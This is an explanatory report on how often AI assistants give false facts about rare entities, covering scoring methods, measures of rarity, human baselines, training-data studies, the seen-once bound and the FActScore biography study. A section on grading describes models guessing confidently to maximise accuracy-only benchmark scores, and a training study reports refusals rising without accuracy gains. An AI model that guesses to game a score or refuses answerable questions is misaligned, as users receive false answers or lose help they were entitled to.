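# How often commercial AI assistants get facts wrong about rare entities, and how that compares with human accuracy

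## What counts as an error, a rare entity and a human comparison

Commercial AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes get facts wrong, especially about rare entities. An entity is any person, place, organisation, work or thing that a question can be about. It is rare if few people have written about it or looked it up, as with a small village or a minor film. How large the problem looks, and whether people do any better, depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. They disagree about what to divide the errors by, what makes an entity rare, and which people to compare the assistants with.

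Each assistant uses a language model, a program that learned to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. The model has no copy of that writing to consult. Anything it learned about a village, for example, is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. An assistant that answers from its parameters alone is working closed-book, as in an exam without notes. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the model gets a few sample questions with their answers, then the test question, and no background text.

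A search-augmented assistant receives retrieved text before it answers. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) test about the simplest arrangement, in which a retrieval program finds the most relevant paragraph of Wikipedia and adds it to the question before the model answers. In commercial products, the model can also write its own queries, open several pages and search again. Often it also chooses whether to search at all, so the same product can be closed-book in one reply and search-augmented in the next. Memory still matters when search is on because, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience*, a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a request before it can search efficiently.

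The usual word for a false answer is hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In its example, a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work. Some researchers use the word only for statements that contradict a document in the model's input. The broader sense is the relevant one here because someone asking about an obscure village mostly wants to know whether the answer is true.

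### Scoring short answers

The clearest tests ask short questions with a single right answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sorts every response into correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect, even though the addition is hedged. A response that tells the user to look it up counts as not attempted, which is an abstention.

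Suppose an assistant faces 100 such questions. It gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and it declines the other 30. These invented numbers yield several different scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Error share (wrong answers out of all questions) | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 20 / 70 | 28.6% |
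| Wrong-when-not-right rate (wrong answers out of everything not correct) | 20 / 50 | 40% |
| Net score (right minus wrong, per 100 questions) | 50 − 20 | 30 |

The error share measures how often a question gets a false answer. The error rate among attempts measures how often an answer is false, so it is the relevant figure once the assistant has answered. The wrong-when-not-right rate measures how often the assistant, when it fails to give the right answer, gives a wrong one instead of declining.

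Sources use "hallucination rate" for two different measures. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, use it for the error share, as does OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current edition of a test of short questions answered without search, uses it for the wrong-when-not-right rate. The invented assistant therefore has a hallucination rate of 20% under the first definition and 40% under the second.

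The gap can get much wider. Suppose a second invented assistant gets 90 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Its error share is 8%, less than half that of the first, but its wrong-when-not-right rate is 80%, twice as high. I would not choose an assistant on its wrong-when-not-right rate alone, and I don't think that rate is enough for anyone who mainly cares about how many false answers they will see.

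Studies also differ in how they count partially correct answers. If the answer key gives 24.8 and the model answers 25, Jackson and colleagues grade the answer partially correct. They count it as neither right nor wrong but keep it in the denominator of their hallucination rate. Sun and colleagues count partially incorrect answers as hallucinations.

A net score is useful because accuracy alone rewards guessing. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones removes most of the incentive to guess. It also puts an assistant that declines every question, and so scores zero, ahead of any assistant with more wrong answers than right ones. Wei and colleagues describe a more general version in which the tester chooses the penalty. If each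 wrong answer loses 9 points, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero. Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that were right. For the first assistant, those figures are 50% and 71.4%, which give an F-score of 58.8%.

Besides the formulas, the instructions given to the model and the answer key affect these numbers. Sun and colleagues tell models to reply "unsure" when they don't know, and Jackson and colleagues tell them to answer only when confident. Without such an instruction, a model would guess at some of the 30 declined questions and get a few right. The answer key can be unreliable. Wei and colleagues found that History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, so an answer that matches one source counts as an error under the other.

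### Scoring long answers

A biography written by an assistant can contain dozens of claims, so a single grade of right or wrong is not very informative. Researchers usually split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. "She grew up in Leeds and trained as a chemist" contains two. Factual precision is the share of these statements that a chosen source supports, and the FActScore study of biographies measures this. Factual recall is the share of the facts the answer should contain that it includes. If a biography contains 40 statements and the source supports 32, its precision is 80%. If a full account needs 64 facts, including those 32, its recall is 50%.

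Precision alone favours an assistant that writes only a few safe sentences. It also depends on how complete the source is, because a true statement counts as unsupported if the source omits it. This will happen more often with rare entities, since reference works contain less about them. Some apparent model errors about obscure people may be true statements that are missing from the source.

The error rate also depends on the unit counted. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, OpenAI measures both the share of claims that are incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. The two rates can differ widely. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, a response with ten claims would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

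### How rare is rare?

The most direct measure of rarity is how often an entity appears in the text a model learned from. Kandpal and colleagues counted this with an entity linker, a program that identifies who or what a name refers to, such as which Dante a sentence is about. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, assuming that a text naming both will often state the connection. The method is noisy. Of 300 matched documents they checked by hand, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

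He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, used a cruder method. They searched an 11-terabyte collection for every known name of each entity and added up the hits. This picks up alternative names, but it also counts mentions of one person toward anyone else with the same name. About two-thirds of the entities appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

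Developers of commercial assistants rarely publish their training text, so outsiders have to count relevant documents in a public collection and assume that the private one is similar. This assumption is fairly reasonable, because Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking trivia questions by number of relevant documents gave nearly the same order in five public collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would be identical order).

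Wikipedia page views are a proxy that is much easier to obtain. Mallen and colleagues use monthly views of the article about the entity in the question, which anyone can get from Wikipedia. But views measure readers' interest, which is only loosely related to how much has been written about the entity. For example, many people may view a very short article about an actor in a new series.

The third approach uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each link two entities, such as Minecraft and the studio that developed it. Entities with more links rank higher. Sun and colleagues prefer to rank by traffic, such as votes for films, ratings for books and citations for academic papers, and use the number of facts where they have no traffic data. They then divide the ranked list into head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. In their example, twelve entities have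 scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and eight 1s, which add up to 24. The head is the first entity, the torso is the next three, and the tail is the remaining eight.

The tail in this sense is less obscure than it sounds. Only 4,880 titles in the film database IMDb are in the head or torso, so the 5,000th most-voted title is already in the tail, along with more than 99.9% of the database. The head, meanwhile, can include people who may be little known. A person's score on IMDb is the sum of the votes for the titles they are known for. This puts Debbi Datz-Pyle, whose listed credit is *The Matrix*, in the top tenth of the head, though I doubt that many people have written about her.

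*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these measures on 35,868 entities and found that they agreed only weakly. The rank correlation was 0.31 between graph links and mentions in a sample of Wikipedia text, 0.24 between graph links and page views, and 0.35 between page views and mentions. ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 links in the graph but exactly one mention in about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. One mention of ESPN in that much Wikipedia text looks implausibly low to me, and the name matching may be at fault, but an error like that can also put a household name in a "rare" group. The comparison left out every entity with a zero on any measure, which likely excluded many of the rarest. He and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation, 0.26, between counts in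 training text and counts in the database Wikidata.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links, article length, number of recorded facts and a few other statistics into one popularity estimate. An unusual value in any one count affects this estimate less than it would affect a measure based on that count alone, but the combined estimate is harder to interpret.

Studies also differ in which entity's popularity they measure. Mallen and colleagues use the entity in the question, while Zhang and colleagues use the entity in the answer. Raul Maradona is far less well known than his brother Diego, so "Who is Raul Maradona's famous brother?" would be a rare-entity question under Mallen's definition and a popular-entity question under Zhang's.

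### Which humans?

"Human accuracy" can refer to at least four quite different things.

The first human comparison is with a person answering from memory, without a phone or notes, which is the closest match to a closed-book model. The result depends a lot on whether that person is, for example, a quiz champion or a passer-by.

Another human baseline is a person with web access and time. People worked under these conditions to build the question set of Wei and colleagues. One person wrote a question and linked to a page that supported the answer, and a second answered it independently and supplied sources. The natural comparison is with a search-augmented assistant, and a fair one would also fix how long the person may search.

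A published text, such as an encyclopedia entry, is a third comparator. It may have had several authors and years of corrections, and nobody had to write it on demand. Its writers could also choose their subject, so an entity that nobody knew enough about may have no entry.

Finally, some studies compare assistants with paid annotators or fact-checkers, who judge claims against a source or find answers in a text they have been given. Kandpal and colleagues use a human score of this kind. Five raters answered each question with the necessary background text available, and each rater's score was their agreement with the other four. This tests careful reading, because the raters did not need to know any of the facts beforehand.

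On the same facts, a model can beat a person answering from memory and lose to a person with a browser. The model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read, but the person with a browser only needs to find one page that states the answer. An encyclopedia is even harder to beat when the answer key comes from it, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions that Wei and colleagues collected.

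Researchers have complained about loose human comparisons for some time. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, noted that machine learning had no agreed framework for measuring human performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that claims of superhuman language ability lack adequate grounding, and asks researchers to publish each annotator's answers so that readers can see the gap between the best and worst annotators. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks testers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. For factual questions, I would add whether people could decline to answer and whether a wrong guess carried a penalty.

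## Training-data studies and theory on why rare facts are missed

Language models are less likely to answer a question correctly when little of their training text mentions the relevant fact. Researchers established this mostly with models from 2021 to 2023, many of them open models whose training text anyone could search. Those models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how accurate current models are. Studies of newer models have found much the same pattern but have somewhat changed the explanation for it.

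### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard sets of factual questions. For each question, they counted the relevant documents in five text collections, including the ones used to train the models they tested. A document was relevant if it mentioned both an entity from the question and the answer entity, as in the example of Dante and Florence. To choose the two entities, they ran the entity linker on each question together with its accepted answers. They used the most common entity among the accepted answers as the answer entity, then chose the entity in the question that shared the most documents with it.

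They discarded every question with a count of zero, because a zero probably meant the linker had made a mistake. This is reasonable for trivia questions, but it excludes any fact missing from the training text.

The researchers then grouped the questions by document count (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and measured accuracy in each group. For the largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the count increased from about 10 to about 10,000. The GPT-Neo models, trained on different text, showed the same trend.

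The number of training documents that mention both the question entity and the answer entity matters more than the fame of either one. Overall, accuracy also correlates with the number of documents that mention the question entity and with the number that mention the answer entity. But among questions where fewer than five documents mention both, neither of these counts predicts accuracy. A model may therefore miss an obscure fact about a very famous person.

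Models seem to miss rare facts because they have trouble remembering them, not because the questions are harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues note that human raters did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This is only partial evidence, because the raters had the background text in front of them, and articles on obscure subjects tend to be short and easy to read. But GPT-Neo models also did better on questions with fewer relevant documents when given the right paragraph.

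The retraining experiment is better evidence. For each range of document counts, Kandpal and colleagues picked 100 TriviaQA questions and deleted every relevant document from C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. This removed about 30% of the collection. They trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, so the deletion made little difference there.

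The deleted documents also contained other information about the same entities, and the model with the reduced text trained for 30% fewer steps, so the size of the drop does not exactly measure the effect of removing the facts. The causal evidence comes from facts with plenty of coverage. The experiment did not test how much a few more mentions of a rare fact would help.

Kandpal and colleagues also asked whether larger models would solve the problem. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items that had fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98). They extended the line and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human performance, over 5 million times as many as the largest BLOOM. Their introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15, still more than 5,000 times as many.

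Neither number is much use as a forecast. The BLOOM models differ in size by a factor of about 300, and the line extends far beyond that range, on the assumption that training methods stay the same. The human accuracy target also comes from raters who had the text in front of them, while the models answered without it. The line does show fairly well how little extra size alone helped with rare facts at the time.

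*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) audited 700 sentences from models' answers. Only 24% were correct when their subject and object never appeared near each other in a reference text, compared with 81% when they did so at least 20 times. This fits the view that models miss facts that are rare in their training data, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that invents a connection between two entities will usually name a pair that never appears together in the reference text, even if both entities are famous and the true fact is common.

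### Accuracy by popularity

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata with templates such as "Who was the director of [film]?". GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model family at the time, answered 35% correctly from memory. On the 4,000 questions about the entities with the fewest page views, it answered 19% correctly, while GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%. Larger models did clearly better only on entities with more than about 10,000 monthly page views.

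This seems to conflict with the steady gains from size that Kandpal and colleagues found on rare questions, but both results are probably right. TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, whereas PopQA includes rarer facts. Mallen and colleagues conclude that a larger model can reliably remember somewhat less popular facts, but that no practical increase in size would extend this to much less popular ones.

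Accuracy on obscure entities can also overstate what a model remembers. Models were highly accurate on questions about which country something is in, and their accuracy showed no trend with popularity, probably because the name often gives the answer away. Models often answered "red" to questions about colour.

Mallen and colleagues then gave GPT-3 one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph with each question. It answered 24% of the questions correctly both with and without the paragraph, 17% only with it and 10% only without it, and got the remaining 49% wrong either way. The net gain was 7 percentage points, mainly from questions about less popular entities. The paragraph contained the answer to 88% of the questions where it helped and 14% of those where it hurt. Their most accurate method retrieved text only for less popular entities and answered 46.5% of questions correctly.

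PopQA does not score abstentions separately, but *Head-to-Tail* does. Sun and colleagues used it to test 16 models on equal numbers of head, torso and tail questions. The first three columns below give shares of all questions, and the last gives wrong answers as a share of attempted questions.

| Model and group | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 36.6% |
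| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama 2 (70B), head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B), torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 (70B), tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86.4% |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about tail entities than about head entities because it declined many more of the tail questions, but a larger share of the answers it did give were wrong. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, declined at about the same rate in every group, so its wrong answers increased as entities became rarer. Whether rare entities lead to more false answers thus depends on how reliably a model declines questions it can't answer correctly, as well as on how many such questions there are.

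The decline is also uneven across subjects. GPT-4's accuracy on films fell from 55.0% in the torso to 10.9% in the tail. Its accuracy on books was slightly higher in the torso (24.3%) than in the head (22.8%).

Sun and colleagues also tested whether rare predicates are harder. A predicate is the kind of fact a question asks for, such as a birthplace or a sister college. They found no consistent pattern across 16 models. GPT-4 scored 42.9% on common predicates and 36.8% on rare ones, while ChatGPT scored 18.6% and 22.3%. As possible reasons, they suggest that a predicate's name usually makes its meaning clear, and that databases tend to record unusual predicates mainly for famous entities. The common group had only 522 questions, so a modest effect could still exist.

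### The seen-once bound

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect errors on rare facts even from a model with a perfect memory. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule predicts, such as a person's birthday. The sum of two numbers is not arbitrary, because it follows from the rules of addition.

The key quantity is the seen-once rate, which is the number of facts of a given kind that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of statements of facts of that kind. Suppose the text states 200 people's birthdays once each and another 40 people's birthdays 20 times each, for a total of 1,000 statements. The seen-once rate is 200 / 1,000, or 20%, even though 200 of the 240 birthdays appear only once.

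This rate estimates how often new text will state a birthday that the training text lacks. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random and treat it as new, there is a 20% chance that it was the only mention of that person's birthday, and that the other 999 therefore lack it. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

The argument also needs the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predict a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements. The statements that a calibrated model produces with a given probability must, on average, have that probability in real text. Since about 20% of birthday statements in new text don't appear in the training text, about 20% of the model's birthday statements won't either. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model has no information about which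 are true and each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one.

With probability at least 99%, the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ seen-once rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the documents are independent, that each contains at most one such fact and that all of them are true. It also requires that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that the statements missing from training are about equally likely to be true, so that no pattern helps the model guess. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis, points out that the version of the bound with weaker assumptions about probabilities guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough. The stronger assumption removes this dependence on the amount of training text.

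OpenAI's 2025 analysis extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It gives the birthday example directly: if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. The exact bound for birthdays is:

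error rate ≥ seen-once rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If δ is zero and N is 1 million, a seen-once rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 7.7%. With 100 million examples, the minimum rises to about 18.0%, and it approaches 20% as the training text grows. A companion result describes a calibrated model that would err at most about 20.1% of the time with 100 million examples, so no general bound can be much stronger.

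δ should be small for a base model because of how pretraining works. If a model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the statements it considers likely, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. Training should find such an easy improvement.

Miao and Kearns found in controlled simulations that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025). They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Both results match the theory, but the simulations are much simpler than a commercial model.

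The unavoidable errors in the bound fall on facts that the training text never states, and facts seen once are used only to estimate how many of those there are. A model with a perfect memory would get every seen-once birthday right. Kandpal and colleagues left out questions with no relevant documents, so the bound cannot explain why BLOOM missed most questions with around ten relevant documents. Those errors must have another cause, such as limited capacity or a failure to learn from a few mentions.

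Kalai and Vempala's theory gives no reason for a model to invent article titles, since the title of a published article usually appears in several places. Models invented titles anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

The bound also doesn't set a minimum error rate for assistants. OpenAI points out that a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it does not imitate the range of statements in ordinary text, but users would not mind. The further training that turns a model into an assistant can also make it less calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

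If an assistant searches and retrieves a page that states the birthday, it no longer has to recall or guess the date. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to make errors about a document it has been given. Search-augmented assistants still make such errors, but the seen-once bound doesn't explain them.

### How grading rewards guessing

OpenAI attributes assistants' tendency to guess, even though they can say "I don't know", to the tests that developers try to do well on. Most of these tests score only accuracy, so even a random guess at a birthday scores higher on average than declining to answer, and a model that maximises its score will never abstain.

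OpenAI found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". WildBench, the tenth, allows partial credit but may still score an abstention below a decent answer that contains a hallucination. OpenAI therefore proposes penalizing wrong answers, as in Wei and colleagues' scheme, and stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions. Each wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points at a threshold of 75%. At that threshold, the expected score from answering when a model is 60% sure is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline.

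This incentive matters most for rare entities, because models are most often unsure about them. It also appears in some training methods, such as that of Fan and colleagues, whose reward penalises wrong answers, refusals and empty answers equally. They compared their method with KnowRL, which trains models to recognise the limits of their knowledge. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, KnowRL had the lowest average accuracy of all the methods, 20.8% against 28.6% for the unmodified model, and longer training produced more refusals without improving accuracy. Accuracy does not measure how many false answers those refusals prevented.

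The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination the benchmarks cause. GPT-4 declined 65% of the tail questions in *Head-to-Tail* when accuracy-only tests were already standard, so developers can evidently train models to abstain despite them. Prompt instructions also matter. When Sun and colleagues removed the option of answering "unsure", ChatGPT's share of wrong answers rose by 13 percentage points on a sample of 150 questions. Current models still differ widely in how often they decline.

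### Errors on facts that a model knows

Models sometimes get a fact wrong that they can state correctly when the question is worded differently. The simplest version of the frequency account, in which a model gets rare facts wrong because it never learned them, doesn't explain these errors. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied them in Llama2-7B-chat, a small open model. They wrote up to four prompts for each kind of fact and looked for facts that the model got right with one prompt and wrong with another. For example, it completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. When the prompt asked for Barrow's professional field, it replied that this was unclear from the biographical information provided.

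Popularity was only weakly related to these errors. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of them by hand into wrong entities, uncertain replies and irrelevant text, and the mix was nearly the same at every level of Wikipedia page views. That comparison cannot show whether errors are more common for obscure entities, because it includes about 50 errors at each level. In a broader, more relevant analysis of facts with four prompts, low page views were only weakly linked to failed answers.

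This is a real but small problem for the frequency account. The evidence comes from one small model, and many of the questions ask for things like a country, a continent or a native language, which a model can often guess from a name. Mallen and colleagues found no popularity trend for country questions either. Including many guessable facts would probably hide some of the effect of rarity.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) has much broader evidence, from 4 million responses by 13 models. It separates facts that a model has not stored (empty shelves) from stored facts that it fails to recall (lost keys). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark, so most of their errors on it were failures of recall. These failures were more common for long-tail facts and for questions about a fact in the reverse direction. The models recalled many of the missed facts when they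 were allowed to reason before answering.

Rarity still predicts errors in these results, but the explanation changes. When the strongest models miss rare facts, they seem to have stored them but failed to recall them more often than they never learned them. The extrapolation to 10^18 parameters therefore seems even less relevant, since a model can improve on rare facts by getting better at recalling what it has already stored. However, the 95–98% storage figure comes from one benchmark, and the share could be much lower for entities that appear only a few times on the web.

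A model that cannot recall a fact could still avoid an error by detecting that it lacks the fact and declining to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues looked for an internal basis for this ability using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. Some patterns were active when the model recognised an athlete or a film, and others when it did not.

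The researchers artificially changed these patterns and made a model refuse questions about entities it knew, and invent details about unknown entities when it would otherwise have declined. They had found the patterns in a base model, but the patterns also controlled refusals in the chat version. Training for chat therefore seems to have used a signal that already existed.

A model may have seen an obscure politician's name often enough to recognise it without having learned where the politician was born. If refusals depend largely on recognition, the model could be more likely to give false answers about entities like this than about completely unfamiliar ones.

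## The FActScore study of hand-checked biographies

PopQA and *Head-to-Tail* test one fact at a time. But someone who asks an assistant about an obscure politician usually gets several paragraphs, and the assistant selects the facts in them. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured errors in such answers by having three commercial systems write short biographies and paying people to check every statement. OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote without outside sources, while PerplexityAI had access to a search engine.

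Researchers still use the method, but the scores are out of date. Both OpenAI models in the study came out in November 2022. In the university lecture slides *Factuality*, O'Connor (2025) labels the results "circa 2023" and says that scores are much higher now.

### From a biography to a score

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikidata entries and Wikipedia pages. They measured each person's rarity by mentions in Wikipedia (using the counts of Kandpal and colleagues) and by page views. They kept the larger number because either count alone can be far too low, for example if the entity linker misses a name. They then sorted people into five bands, from "very rare" (below 100) to "very frequent" (100,000 or more), and into four world regions by citizenship. They sampled evenly from the resulting 20 groups, taking about nine people per group and 37 per band.

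Sampling people evenly across rarity levels is good for studying rarity, but it makes the overall scores hard to interpret. If users mostly ask about well-known people, a typical biography in 2023 was more accurate than these averages suggest. But even the "very rare" people have a Wikipedia page, so the sample leaves out anyone more obscure.

Each system received the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name. Min and colleagues filtered out refusals to answer. InstructGPT split the remaining biographies into atomic facts, and human annotators revised the results, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

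How a sentence is split into facts affects the score. In one of the examples that InstructGPT received, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins yields "was the Command Module Pilot", "was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" and the same statement with "in 1969" added. If a biography got only the year wrong, two of these three facts would still count as correct. Every fact also has the same weight, so a wrong nationality lowers the score as much as a wrong film credit.

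A separate group of freelancers then gave each fact one of three labels:

- Supported: English Wikipedia shows that the fact is correct.
- Not-supported: Wikipedia contradicts the fact, or does not contain enough to verify it.
- Irrelevant: the fact has nothing to do with the request, or no longer belongs in the biography once the checker has corrected an earlier error.

These freelancers had listed fact-checking as their expertise, passed a two-hour qualification test and earned $15–25 an hour. They could search all of English Wikipedia but were told not to use other sources or their own knowledge. According to one of Min's slides, which O'Connor reproduces, checking three biographies took about 25 minutes. Three average biographies contained about 102 facts, so the checkers spent roughly 15 seconds on each fact, although one passage often settles several facts at once.

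Two people independently checked 10% of the data. They agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. About 70% of the disagreements concerned facts that are open to debate. For example, the title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia article calls him an inventor, but the article explains that Alexander Graham Bell had built a metal detector decades before Fischer patented his. Another 21% were plain mistakes by the checkers.

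The score itself is simple:

f(y) = supported facts in biography y / all atomic facts in y

FActScore = the average of f(y) over all the biographies that the system agreed to write

The score is factual precision averaged over biographies, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. If 8 of 10 facts are right in one biography and 20 of 40 in another, the score is 65% (the average of 80% and 50%), even though only 56% of the 50 facts are right.

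Scoring each atomic fact shows differences in accuracy that a single grade for the whole text would hide. ChatGPT correctly described Bridget Moynahan as an American actress and model, but listed *Grey's Anatomy* among her best-known roles. StableLM, a small open model, described her as a filmmaker who had created *General Hospital* with her husband. Both biographies contain errors, but ChatGPT's scored 66.7% and StableLM's 10.0%.

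### Scores with and without irrelevant facts

The first five columns of figures below come from Min and colleagues. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the supported share divided by the sum of the supported and not-supported shares.

| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore | Score without irrelevant facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
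| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

The published scores count irrelevant facts as failures, just like false ones. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the requests, and dividing 50.0 by 85.8 gives its score of 58.3%, so the denominator must include irrelevant facts. Excluding them raises PerplexityAI's score by 14 percentage points to about 85%, and ChatGPT's by 6 to about 65%. These recalculated scores are approximate because they divide averages instead of averaging the result for each biography.

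The irrelevant label covers different problems, so neither version is simply the right one. When asked about John Estes, one system described the actor William Estes. The checkers marked all four facts in the sentence as irrelevant, but a user would surely call that a failure. In other cases, counting irrelevant facts as errors counts one mistake twice. One biography of Ylona Garcia said she appeared in a programme that the checkers could not connect with her. They marked her appearance as not supported, then marked the statement that the programme is a TV show as irrelevant.

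The "irrelevant" label can even penalise a true statement about the right person, because the checkers corrected each biography as they went along. Their instructions give the example of a text that names the wrong debut film for the actor Brad Johnson, which the checker replaces with the right one, *Nam Angels*. If a later sentence says that Johnson appeared in *Nam Angels*, the checker must mark this as irrelevant because the corrected text already contains it.

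Min and colleagues found that irrelevant facts from InstructGPT and ChatGPT mostly depended on an earlier error. PerplexityAI also often copied search results that had little to do with the request. As an estimate of how often PerplexityAI made unsupported claims about the person, about 15% is better than the 28.5% that its FActScore implies. The published score is more useful for judging how much of the text was worth reading.

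ChatGPT averaged 35 facts per biography, InstructGPT 26 and PerplexityAI 41. If the shares in the table hold for biographies of every length, about 11 facts per biography were unsupported for both ChatGPT and InstructGPT, and about 5 for PerplexityAI. On that assumption, ChatGPT scored higher than InstructGPT by adding more true statements, not by making fewer false ones.

FActScore also does not measure recall, so a biography loses no points for what it leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate text about Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded from it. A system can also raise its score by declining the hard requests. If a declined biography counted as zero, the scores would equal the supported shares in the table, with ChatGPT at 50.0% and PerplexityAI at 64.9%. The order of the three systems would stay the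 same.

### Rare people and later sentences

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Some summaries of the study wrongly attribute the 16% to PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI's score fell by half between the same two groups, compared with four-fifths for ChatGPT, so its search seems to have reduced the problem without removing it. When Min and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of atomic facts, PerplexityAI's relative drop was larger, at 64%.

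Each band has only about 37 people, and ChatGPT declined some of the requests, so a few unusual biographies could noticeably shift the 16% figure. But the drop in accuracy for rarer people is much too large to be an accident of sampling, and all three systems showed it.

A more serious worry is that some of the unsupported statements about obscure people were true but missing from Wikipedia. To test this, Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had given about rare or very rare people. Three were true. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Wikipedia did not mention but Google Books listed.

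This correction is too small to explain the drop. If 10% of ChatGPT's failures on the rarest people were really true statements, its score would rise from 16% to about 24%. Only 30 facts were checked, so the real share could plausibly be as high as 27%. Even that would raise the score only to about 39%, less than half of its score for the most famous people.

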